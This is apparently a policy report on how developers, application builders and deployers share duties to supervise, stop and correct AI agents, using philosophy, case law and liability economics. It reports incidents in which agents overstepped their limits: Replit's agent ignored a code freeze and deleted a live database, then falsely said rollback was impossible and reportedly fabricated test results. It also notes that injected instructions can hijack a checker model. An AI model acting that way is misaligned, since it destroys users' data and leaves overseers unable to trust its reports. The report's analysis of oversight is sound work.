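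Such mixtures are normal in Miller's theory. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), he looked for the links to people in trouble that make a particular party responsible for helping them. As Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, this "connection theory" applies to situations that it would be morally unacceptable to leave alone. Responsibility then depends on who caused the situation, who is to blame, who can help and who has benefited. A shared community also counts, in the way that parents have an extra reason to search for a missing child who is their own. No connection always outweighs the others. In Miller's words, "there is no algorithm", and people have to rely on their intuitions about which matters more.

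Collins (2016), in *Distributing states' duties*, lists a further connection, "outcome responsibility", that fits the refusals well. A party has outcome responsibility when a result counts as its doing, whether or not it is to blame. The refusals resulted from the three companies' choices and not from bad luck, so the companies may be obliged to help put things right even if none of them is to blame.

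The weakness of Miller's theory is that it leaves so much to judgement. Three companies with different intuitions could argue through a weekend while customers kept paying twice. They would be less uncertain if they considered one duty at a time, because a connection such as causation can matter a lot for one duty and hardly at all for another.

### Who is next in line?

Companies do not always do what a principle requires of them. The shop may be closed, short of staff or careless, and then someone else may have to act. Goodin dealt with this possibility in *Apportioning responsibilities* (1987), which he later reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*.

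Goodin contrasts "blame-responsibility", which looks back at people's intentions and carelessness, with "task-responsibility", which starts with the jobs people have and then considers how well they did them. In one of his examples, a neglected child dies. The neighbours had watched the neglect for a long time, while the health visitor, an official who checks on infants, had only to make a brief inspection and failed to do so. If blame depended on how likely and how serious the harm was, the neighbours might deserve more of it. But Goodin thinks most people would blame the health visitor more, because noticing neglect was the health visitor's job.

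The payment company, which saw the paired charges but had no duty to look for them, is in much the same position as the neighbours. If the software firm had agreed to monitor payments, its failure would be worse than the payment company's, even if the payment company could see the charges more easily.

People can also have different responsibilities for the same task. Goodin's example is a godparent, who has a back-up duty to raise a child if the parents do not. For this arrangement to work, the parents and godparent only need to know whose turn it is to act, not how much more responsible one is than the other. Goodin considers this clarity so important that he treats the lack of it as an excuse. A security guard who fails to search a corridor has a better defence if he justifiably thought another guard was searching it than if he thought a bomb unlikely.

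Goodin says little about why a task should go to one person rather than another, but he thinks capacity is a large part of the answer. Some people are better placed to act, or to know when action is needed. In some emergencies, everyone else also needs to stay out of the way, and then it helps if one person is the obvious choice. For example, an agreed order would keep the retailer and the payment company from both refunding the same charge.

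The order in which companies become responsible for a duty need not depend only on their ability to carry it out. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, considers when a corporation should step in because a government has failed to act, and finds capacity alone too simple a test. If capacity alone decided the order, the largest company in a value chain would be next in line for almost every duty. A back-up duty for an AI agent also needs a definite trigger, such as an hour without a reply to an urgent warning. Without one, the back-up company cannot tell whether the company with the primary duty has failed or is only slow.

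### Must one company take up another's slack?

A company with a backup duty may object that it has already done its share. Philosophers have debated this objection in connection with famine, refugees and climate change. In one example, two strangers are at a pond where two children are drowning. It seems fair for each to save one child, but one stranger walks away. The other saves a child and could easily save the second as well.

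In *Taking up the slack*, Miller (2013, first published 2011) considers groups that can avert a harm together and can divide the work fairly. He argues that justice does not require those who have done their share to do the others' share too. If two strangers could each save one of two drowning children, and one stranger leaves, responsibility for the second child remains with the one who left. The stranger who stayed and saved the first child may be admirable for going back into the water, but a fair division of the duty could not demand it. Liam Murphy reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks the extra demand would be unfair.

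Anja Karnein replied in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2014). She grants that the extra work is unfair and that the defaulter remains responsible, but she separates what the strangers owe each other from what they owe the child. The child has done nothing to lose a claim to rescue, and a grievance between the two adults does not reduce that claim. Karnein concludes that there is a duty to take up the slack in a number of circumstances.

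*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that when some people fail to help, others must take up the slack, but those who failed have wronged the slack takers as well as the victims. The article calls the wrong to the slack takers "burden dumping". It occurs when someone fails to help through a blameworthy disregard of good reasons to act, and the failure leaves others with more to do.

In another version of this case, the retailer is a shop with two employees, neither of whom checks the agent between Friday evening and Monday morning. Shoppers pay twice all weekend. The developer receives warnings from several of them and has the power to suspend the agent. It has tested its model, published clear instructions and told its own customers about the update.

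On Miller's view, the developer may suspend the agent but has no duty of justice to do so, since it has done its part and supervision was the shop's job. If the developer had released the update without notice, suspending the agent would be correcting its own failure rather than taking up someone else's slack. On Karnein's view, the developer owes the customers action even though the shop has treated it unfairly, so it should suspend the agent now and dispute the cost with the shop later. On the burden-dumping account, the developer also has a stronger complaint if the shop chose not to supervise the agent than if it was unable to through no fault of its own. A shop that never had the means to supervise an agent was given too large a share of the duties from the start.

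Karnein's argument is stronger when the developer knows about the fault and can easily stop it. The customers did not choose how the companies divided their work. Unlike the stranger at the pond, the developer also sells the use of the model and profits from the shop's business, so it has less reason to complain about an occasional extra burden.

Miller's position is stronger when the defaults become routine. A developer with a hundred thousand small customers could be expected to watch all of them every weekend. The back-up duty would then have become the main duty, and it would require knowledge of those businesses that the developer does not have. Suspending an agent could also do more harm than the fault, for example if the agent also answers urgent questions from patients. A back-up duty to suspend is therefore easiest to defend when the developer has received reliable warnings, the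 deployer has not responded, and stopping the faulty function would do less damage than leaving it on.

### Performing a duty without giving it away

If the developer does suspend the agent, it has performed a task that belonged to the shop, but the shop still has its duty to the customers. Lawyers call an especially strict form of this idea a "non-delegable duty". The term is misleading, because the holder may delegate the work but remains responsible for its being done with proper care.

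*Woodland v Essex County Council* concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson that the education authority had left to an outside contractor. Normally, an organisation that chooses an independent contractor carefully is not liable for the contractor's carelessness. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court held that the authority could be liable here even if it had not been careless itself.

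Lord Sumption described the features of such a case. The victim is especially dependent on the defendant, as a pupil or a patient is, and was already in its care. The victim has no control over whether the defendant does the job itself or hires someone else. The defendant has handed over part of the duty of protection it had taken on, and the contractor has performed that part carelessly.

Courts have also applied the idea to machines. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly, though the driver had no reason to suspect a fault. The Supreme Court of California still held the driver liable to the person in the other car, because the duty to keep a car's brakes in working order was non-delegable, meaning that the driver could hire a mechanic to maintain the brakes but remained responsible to others on the road.

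Neither case would decide a dispute about shoes, because *Woodland* was about physical injury to a child in someone's care, and few business duties are non-delegable in this sense. The retailer has to repay a customer for a simpler reason, which is that it took the money under a contract of sale and owes back what it should not have taken. But the reasoning in the two cases shows why some duties cannot simply move to whoever does the work. A duty that rests on capacity or low cost can follow the work. If the retailer hires a new software firm, the job of correcting the payment code goes to that firm, because only it can now do the job well. A duty that rests on someone's dependence moves only when that person comes to depend on somebody else. Two companies can agree on who will pay in the end, but their agreement cannot take away a customer's claim against one of them.

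The shop can therefore pay the software firm to watch the agent all weekend, and the firm may well do it better than two tired employees. If the firm misses a double charge, the customer can still ask the shop for a refund.

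## Which party can in practice supervise, stop and correct an agent?

Having someone watch an agent helps only if that person can see what the agent does and can stop it. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, written in 2023 when agents were still rudimentary, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI considered who could stop an agent. They imagined a user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

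Four parties could have prevented the agent's purchase from the airline. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the application builder could have made the agent get approval before buying anything. The user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend money, and the airline could have required a person to confirm the purchase. Shavit and colleagues worried that each party could therefore blame the others, and wanted society to agree on baseline good practices for each.

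The four precautions work at different times. Better training makes such mistakes rarer for every customer, but the developer has to do it before the agent receives the request. An approval step works at the moment of purchase. After the purchase, only the airline could refund the money, and the developer could only make future mistakes less likely.

### The model developer

The developer has the widest reach of any party. Through training, it sets how the model behaves without specific instructions. Shavit and colleagues suggested, for instance, that a model should assume that users would rather not spend money, and should ask when their wishes are unclear. They conceded that no developer could guarantee a model's behaviour in advance, and focused on controls that would work however the developer had trained it.

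If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can scan all of the model's traffic for misuse, and may notice a fault that affects many customers before any single customer sees a pattern. But the developer sees only the text that goes into and out of the model. With the refund agent, that text would include two requests to charge the same card, but not the bank statement that shows whether both charges went through.

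Suspending an account is quick but imprecise, because the account usually belongs to the application builder. Suspending the software firm's account would shut down the agents of all its clients, including those that were working well. Without a model, an agent cannot plan another step, but a payment it has already requested may still go through, and its passwords remain valid.

When the model runs on the developer's servers, only the developer can change it or restore an earlier version. If the developer keeps the old version available alongside the new one, each deployer can switch back to it without affecting anyone else.

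### The application builder

The builder has finer controls than the developer. It decides which tools the model can call and which calls need a person's approval. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. However, Shavit and colleagues pointed out that an agent with permission to send emails could get around such limits by persuading a person to take a step that the software forbids.

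The builder is also well placed to keep a log. AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, describes a company's agent that issues a refund in a few seconds. The company may later need to explain which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. The builder can record the model version and the data automatically, but it has to get the policy from the company.

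Somebody has to read the agent's log, and people may not have the time. Shavit and colleagues proposed that a second AI model check the agent's actions. If the checker is the same model as the agent's own, the cost of running the system may double, and builders who compete on price will be tempted to economise. A smaller checker is cheaper but may miss more. A malicious instruction that takes over the agent may also take over the checker when it reads the log, leaving the attack unreported.

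Stopping an agent cleanly takes preparation. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting for five people, and someone shuts it down after it has sent two invitations. Shavit and colleagues suggested that the agent should have a message ready to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. The refund agent would need something similar for a customer who has paid the difference on a new pair of shoes when the warehouse has not yet received the order.

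A developer that finds a fault in its own code can correct it for every deployer at once, but it knows much less about how each deployer uses the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses create agents by filling in templates. Breeze asks for approval of actions by default, but a business can let an agent run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues regard the finished agent as a joint product that neither side fully controls. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

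### The deployer and its suppliers

A deployer's strongest power is to revoke the agent's access to the deployer's own accounts. Without waiting for the software firm's help desk, the shoe retailer can cancel the credentials that let the agent charge cards, and the agent can still answer questions about sizes. Shavit and colleagues treated this power as separate from shutting down the whole agent, and thought that builders should perhaps be required to give users both.

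The deployer can also review individual cases and correct many errors. The retailer can compare a refusal with its own policy and refund a double charge, but it cannot unsend an email and may have to pay a courier to retrieve a parcel. Too many cases can overwhelm the reviewers. Shavit and colleagues imagined a lender whose loan chatbot normally fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to take over when it does. If a shared fault brought down every copy of the chatbot, lending would stop.

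A deployer depends on the product's built-in controls to halt the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once. Twelve of the 30 either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached their usage limit. Two of the five browser agents, which operate web pages on a user's behalf, gave the user no easy way to step in before the agent finished.

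A deployer generally cannot repair the model or the builder's code. It can reword its own instructions, narrow the agent's access and report the fault, but then it has to wait for a fix.

Companies other than the developer and deployer can sometimes stop an agent or block its actions. A payment company, for example, can block a duplicate charge. Shavit and colleagues suggested that the operator of the data centre might stop an agent whose user is unwilling or unable to do so. The operator would need to know roughly which agents were running on its machines, and customers may not want it to know.

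### When the developer keeps no records or releases the weights

Everything above assumes that the developer runs the model and keeps a record of what customers send to it, but neither is always true. Stored conversations are a privacy risk, as Shavit and colleagues noted, so a hospital or a bank may insist that the developer delete them at once. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

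| Party | Developer runs the model and keeps records | Developer runs the model but keeps no records | Someone else runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can review past use, suspend accounts and change the model | Can still suspend accounts and change the model, but has to ask customers what happened | Can publish a warning and a better version, but cannot see or stop existing copies |
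| Application builder | Has its own logs, but depends on the developer for the model | Its logs may be the only detailed record | If it runs the model, can keep, replace, retrain or switch off the version it uses |
| Deployer | Controls its own accounts and knows its own cases | The same, and may have to supply examples of the fault | The same, plus the builder's new powers if it runs the model itself |

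Deleting records limits a developer's ability to investigate faults more than its ability to prevent them. The developer can still check each request automatically as it passes through, but it could not look up last week's refused refunds to see whether its update had caused them. The software firm would have to supply those records, and if it had kept no log either, only the customers' complaints and the shop's records would remain. A promise to delete data is therefore safer when it also specifies who will keep enough of a record to trace a fault.

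When a deployer runs an agent on downloaded weights, the developer can no longer watch the agent or suspend anyone's access, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. But the deployer gains control over when the model changes. If the shoe shop's agent had run on downloaded weights, it would have kept its old model until the software firm replaced it, and the firm could have tested the new one first. The firm would also have taken on the developer's work of watching for misuse, and it may not have the staff or skill for that.

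Sometimes a cloud company runs a downloaded model and sells access to it. The cloud company can suspend customers much as a developer would, though it may know little about how the model was trained. A rule that required only "the developer" to suspend a dangerous agent would therefore not cover the company able to do so.

### What agent makers disclose

A deployer can make up for some of what it cannot see by choosing a well-documented product. Staufer and colleagues tested how far this is possible by looking for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents as of the end of 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of these gaps, 135, were among the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Agents for businesses lacked the largest share of those 240 entries, with 66% missing, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

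The makers of 25 of the 30 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a safety report on the agent itself. Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer could often read about the model but not about the product built on it. The shoe retailer could not have learned from a report on the model that the software firm's code sent payment requests without a reference number.

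These figures measure only what companies publish, so they probably understate what the companies do. A maker may test its agent privately or show the results to paying customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four made substantive comments. The researchers also left out agents built for a single field, which would include many customer-service agents. Even so, the makers that published least were often those selling to businesses, which have to decide which tools and data to give the agent.

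### Assigning measures to parties

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, used published research and expert interviews to map safety measures for agents to the parties in the chain. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presented a draft of the mapping in April 2025, when the full report was close to publication. The mapping divides each measure among the parties as tasks of different depth.

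Staes-Polet gave the example of identifying risks. Model developers map the broad ways a model could cause harm. Further down the chain, the task narrows to specific scenarios, and deployers need only fill in a form. This division reflects differences in expertise, resources and information. The model developer bears a particular responsibility because it has the most resources and technical skill.

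A shop with two employees can realistically fill in a form, but the form's value depends on its questions. A question about how the shop decides whether shoes are "unworn" might have exposed the refund agent's problem before any customer did, while a question about which business sector the agent will serve would not have helped. The builder has to write the useful questions, because the developer does not know the product and the shop does not know which of its habits will matter.

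The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned the main responsibility to developers and governance bodies. They gave users and members of the public mostly "minimal" or "moderate" responsibility, although they rated these groups as the most vulnerable. They also gave companies that supply computing power comparatively low responsibility ratings.

These ratings are only limited evidence of who can stop an agent, because the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert could rate developers highly because they believe developers ought to lead, without believing that developers could intervene in a particular shop. The survey's categories also differ from the ones used here. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, an "AI deployer" puts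 AI into products or services, whether for its own staff or for the public. That covers both the software firm and the retailer, so the ratings cannot help divide duties between them.

The survey's organisers argue that for the gravest dangers, such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, measures by deployers or users would come too late or be too small. If an agent charges a customer twice, however, the retailer that deployed it can cancel a credential in a minute.

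### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent destroyed a customer's live data, and both companies involved publicly described what happened. The agent belonged to Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. The customer was Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr. In this report's terms, Lemkin was the deployer and Replit was the application builder. Replit also supplied the database.

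Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had ordered a code freeze, which prohibited any changes to the software. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. It had direct access to the live database, and when some of its queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted a collection of executives' contact details.

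Nobody stopped the deletion. When Lemkin discovered the loss, he asked the agent about restoring the data. The agent replied that this was impossible because Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, did not cover the case. In posts reprinted by LatestLY, Lemkin then reported that the rollback had worked. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, the agent had also reportedly fabricated test results and data. A deployer who relied on the agent's reports would have been misled about both the damage and whether it could be repaired.

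Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, but the Fast Company article credits Replit. Both may be partly right if Lemkin used a function that Replit had built. In any case, recovery needed the deployer's persistence as well as the builder's backup, and a customer who believed the agent might have given up.

Only Replit could change the product. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to Lemkin's public post, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had worked through the weekend on a remedy. Replit began to separate the development database from the one that serves live customers. Fortune reported that it also improved the rollback function and created a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation was still in testing when heise online's *Artificial intelligence* covered the story, and Lemkin was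 to receive compensation. Replit's documentation now describes a separate live database as standard for published apps.

Lemkin had tried to control the agent through instructions, and Replit later controlled it through permissions. A better model might have respected the code freeze, but a separate database protects the data even if the model ignores the freeze. SaaStr accepted some of the blame because it had never considered that the preview and the live app shared one database. Lemkin could have asked about this, but Replit had designed the arrangement and could protect all its customers with one change, so it was much better placed to prevent the loss.

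Later cases suggest that people often cannot step in while an agent is deleting something. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's data in nine seconds. Even an attentive employee could hardly have read the command in that time, so limits on access and good backups have to be in place before the agent starts.

Without a backup, neither the developer nor the deployer may be able to undo the damage an agent causes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season and months of work. The developer can still change the product after such a loss, but that does not restore the programme.

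### When the developer runs the agent itself

Lemkin needed Replit to change the product, and Replit needed Lemkin to report the fault. By contrast, in some 2026 incidents, AI developers were testing their own agents when the agents affected outsiders. The developer had trained the model, set up the agent, chosen its permissions and put it to work. It could read the full record, cut off the agent's access, alter the test and retrain the model without asking anyone. It could not plausibly argue that another company should have been supervising the agent.

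When one company holds all the powers, it can correct a fault as soon as someone there notices it, but it loses the check that a separate customer provides. Replit had a paying customer who knew what his database should contain and complained loudly when it was empty. A developer running a test has no such customer, so it has to watch more closely itself or depend on strangers to report the damage.

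Third parties whose systems an agent reaches during a developer's test can do little to supervise or correct it. They have no contract with the developer and no access to its logs, and may not know that an agent was involved. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, distinguishes agents that work together under one company's control from agents that interact across organisational boundaries. That boundary matters here too, because a developer's control over its test does not extend to other organisations' systems. The owner of such a system can block the agent's traffic and restore its own files, but cannot switch off the agent.

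The owner of a system that an agent is damaging must find out whose agent it is before asking them to stop or correct it. Shavit and colleagues suggested giving each agent an identifier that leads back to a responsible person or company, at least for dealings that involve money or private data. Practice at the end of 2025 fell far short of this. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents they studied published stable details by which a website could recognise them, and that six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where they came from. With most of the others, the system's owner might not have known whom to contact.

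## How does the division of duties change the care each party takes?

A company that could prevent a failure may not do so if another company will pay for the harm. Economists therefore judge a division of duties partly by the precautions it leads each party to take. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the theory, including "bilateral" accidents, whose likelihood depends on the care of both the injurer and the victim. The best outcome minimizes the total of both parties' spending on care plus the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

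When one precaution is enough to prevent a loss, only the cheapest cost avoider needs to act. For example, a reference number alone could stop the refund agent's double charges. Preventing other failures requires precautions from both parties, because the developer's tests catch some faults and the deployer's monitoring catches others.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent could fail in a way that costs $1,000,000, for instance by wiping a retailer's order records. The developer, which here also built the application, can test its updates for $30,000 a year, and the deployer can monitor the agent for the same amount.

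| Who takes care | Yearly chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| One of them | 6% | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Both | 1% | $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |

Both companies should take care, because the second precaution costs $30,000 and reduces the expected loss by $50,000. If each company knows these figures and minimises its own costs, whether it takes care depends on who pays for a failure.

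If the deployer bears every loss, the developer saves $30,000 by not testing and risks nothing. The deployer then expects to pay $100,000 without monitoring and $90,000 with it, so it monitors, and the two parties' combined expected cost is $90,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns more generally that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that a rule shields from losses is likely to invest too little in prevention.

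Splitting every loss equally, whatever each company did, is worse, though it may seem fairer. If the deployer monitors, the developer expects to pay $35,000 with testing ($30,000 plus half of $10,000) and $30,000 without. If the deployer does not monitor, the developer expects to pay $60,000 with testing and $50,000 without. The developer therefore saves money by not testing, whether or not the deployer monitors. The deployer faces the same costs, so it saves money by not monitoring. As a result, neither takes care, and each expects to pay $50,000 instead of the $35,000 it would expect to pay if both took care.

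The third rule gives the developer a duty to test and the deployer a duty to monitor. If only one company breaches its duty, it pays the whole loss. If both breach, they pay half each, and if both comply, the deployer bears whatever loss remains. The developer now pays $30,000 if it tests. If it does not, it expects to pay $60,000 when the deployer monitors and $50,000 when the deployer does not, so it tests. Knowing this, the deployer expects to pay $40,000 if it monitors and $60,000 if it does not, so it monitors.

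| Rule | Who takes care | Developer's expected cost | Deployer's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer bears every loss | Deployer | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Equal split | Neither | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Defined duties | Both | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

The third rule resembles what Shavell calls comparative negligence, with the deployer in the victim's position. He shows that this rule leads both sides to take the right amount of care if courts set the duties at the right level. If the law instead required $35,000 of testing, the developer would spend the extra $5,000 even if it prevented nothing, because spending only $30,000 on testing and paying for the remaining failures would cost it $40,000 in total.

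Defined duties do less to control how widely companies use the agent. *Sharing Residual Liability* points out that people can also prevent accidents by doing risky things less often. Even when everyone complies, each additional shop that runs the agent adds $10,000 a year in expected losses. Because the deployer pays for these losses, it has a reason to do without an agent of little value to it, but the developer has no such reason to limit its sales. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care can lead both parties to choose the right levels of care and activity.

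### Why no fixed split works

An unequal split does not solve the problem either. When the deployer monitors, the developer's testing reduces the expected loss by $50,000, so the developer will spend $30,000 on testing only if it bears more than 60% of any loss. The deployer likewise will monitor only if it bears more than 60%, so for both to take care, their shares would have to add up to more than 120%.

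In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström identified the general problem among people who work together. He studied a team whose members share what they produce, where anyone can observe the team's total output but not how hard each member works. His abstract calls the result "free riding", since a member who works an extra hour puts in all the effort but receives only part of what it produces.

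Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmström's paper. The team does best if each member keeps working until the burden of another hour on that member equals the value it adds to the team's output. But a member who receives half of any extra output stops when the burden of another hour exceeds half of that value. To work the right amount, each member must receive all of the extra output. This is impossible with two or more members, because their shares can't add up to more than 100%.

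This version of the argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, so Border also proves the result for rules with sudden jumps, such as bonuses. If output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. In a team of five, the cuts would have to total about five times the lost output, but a rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay only by the amount lost.

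Holmström's remedy is to let a team's total pay differ from the value of its output. Each member might receive a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it misses, even narrowly, in which case an outsider keeps what the team produced. Under this approach, the developer and the deployer would each pay $1,000,000 if the agent failed, with half of the total covering the damage and half going to the state. If one company took care, the other would expect to pay $40,000 if it also took care and $60,000 if it did not. Both would therefore take care, and no court would have to find out who had been careless.

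Under Holmström's remedy, the companies would lose $2,000,000 over a $1,000,000 failure, so they could both gain by hiding it. They may also dislike risk, and Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that the remedy does not generally work for people who do.

Defined duties avoid Holmström's problem differently, by putting the whole loss on a company when it alone breaches its duty, without charging anyone twice. This works only if someone can tell which company breached.

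### When nobody can prove a breach

If the developer skips its tests, investigators might be able to prove it in only 40% of failures and treat the developer as having complied in the rest. With the deployer monitoring, a developer that does not test then expects to pay 40% of $60,000, or $24,000. This is less than the $30,000 cost of testing, so the developer stops testing. The deployer still monitors, and the total cost returns to $90,000, the same as when the deployer bears every loss.

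Shavell proposes raising damages proportionally to offset the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. A developer that investigators catch 40% of the time would pay $2,500,000 for a $1,000,000 loss, which brings its expected cost back to $60,000. But he warns that higher damages can do harm when courts misjudge who was careful. A company that fears being wrongly blamed may spend more on precautions than they are worth.

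Courts also cannot enforce precautions that they cannot observe. They might verify that a developer sent notice of an update, but not how hard its engineers looked for faults. Under a rule of defined duties, the developer has a reason to send the notice but little reason to look harder for faults. A company that pays for every remaining loss has a reason to take precautions whether or not a court can observe them. In the example, as long as the developer complies, a deployer that fails to monitor loses the same $60,000 whether or not anyone can prove its lapse.

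A party that must pay for unexplained losses has more reason to be careful, even where nobody can check its care. This is an argument for leaving those losses with the party whose care is harder to check. With an AI agent, that party may well be the developer, since outsiders can seldom see how it trained and tested the model. But the deployer decides how much to use the agent, and it would have less reason to limit that use if someone else paid for unexplained losses.

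An experiment suggests that jurors may also blame the wrong party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the person using the system, the company providing it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

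About 36% of the participants had put some blame on the system. In 73% of the verdicts that did so, at least part of that blame moved to the user or the victim. Much of this shift may have been rescaling, since everyone's share has to grow when one party drops out. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found such a shift in 27% of these verdicts. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame its provider separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". If real jurors reason like this, providers can expect to pay less for carelessness and so have less reason to take care.

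### A company too poor to pay

A company that cannot pay $1,000,000 has less reason to prevent a loss of that size. Shavell calls this the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose the loss is money owed to customers and the deployer is a shop with $200,000. The shop expects to pay $12,000 (6% of $200,000) without monitoring and $32,000 with it, so it does not monitor. The developer still tests, but a failure would leave customers $800,000 short.

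A company can still take care even if its assets are somewhat less than the harm it could do. A developer with $600,000 expects to lose $36,000 by not testing, which is more than the tests cost, so it tests. A developer with $400,000 expects to lose only $24,000 and does not test. These figures ignore that spending on care reduces the assets a company has left to lose. Shavell finds the same pattern in general: when liability depends on a breach, limited assets reduce care only once they are well below the possible harm.

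One remedy is compulsory insurance. If an insurer covered the shop's whole liability and could see whether it monitored the agent, a fair premium would be about $10,000 with monitoring and $60,000 without, so the shop would monitor. It might not buy the insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses it could never have paid. The remedy backfires if the insurer cannot see whether the shop monitors, because the shop then pays the same premium either way.

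Shavell also suggests holding a second party liable if it has some control over the poorer party, as when a large contractor is held liable for harm caused by a small subcontractor. A developer could have that kind of control if it made spending limits a condition of using its model. Another possibility is to bar companies with few assets from the activity, but that would exclude some small companies whose agents do more good than harm.

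### Bargaining between the two

The companies may be able to correct a poor rule themselves. For example, if the deployer bears every loss, and tests that cost the developer $30,000 would save the deployer $50,000, the deployer could pay the developer $40,000 to run them and both would gain.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing firms that use its AI. In one version, the provider and each firm bargain over both the fee and the firm's safety work. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and nobody's care or profit changes.

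Under the equal split, the two companies could agree that both will take care, which would save each of them $15,000. But this agreement would be harder to keep than to make, because once the deployer has started monitoring, the developer can save another $5,000 by secretly skipping the tests. The deployer therefore needs proof of testing, the same evidence that a rule of defined duties depends on.

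In Tsoy's main model, a provider with many customers may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. The provider pays the full cost of improving its AI model but receives only part of the benefit, through the fees it negotiates with each firm. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they do not do so when each negotiates separately.

Competition could replace bargaining if buyers knew how safe each product was. Shavell shows that firms would then take care even without liability, because buyers would count the risk as part of the price. If buyers know only the average risk, a careful firm cannot charge more than a careless one and has no reason to spend money on care. The market for agents looks closer to this second case, since most makers publish no results from their own safety tests.

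Even two companies that cooperate perfectly may neglect harm to people outside their agreement. Suppose customers bear $400,000 of the $1,000,000 loss and never claim it. The companies would together expect to pay $60,000 if neither takes care and $66,000 if one or both do, so they would agree to take no care. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, find a related problem in a model of agents that operate their users' online accounts. The provider gains only part of the value of making the agent safer, because some of the harm would fall on the online platform or on other people.

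### A safety rule for only one company

A regulator could also require a minimum level of safety directly. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens when such a rule applies to only one company. A general-purpose producer, which corresponds to the model developer, makes a technology that a specialist adapts for a particular use. The specialist is usually closer to an application builder than to a deployer. They act in this order:

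1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the producer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The producer invests and brings the technology to some level of safety.
4. The specialist adds to it or withdraws. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.
5. The companies share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

The paper's main result is that a weak minimum safety requirement imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no regulation at all. In one example, revenue equals the product's level of safety, and each company's cost equals the square of the safety it adds. If the companies share the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

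Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies would have achieved without the requirement. The producer can stop investing, because it knows the specialist will make up the difference. The specialist pays for all 0.49 and keeps a profit of only about 0.005, which is still better than withdrawing. The producer's profit rises to 0.245.

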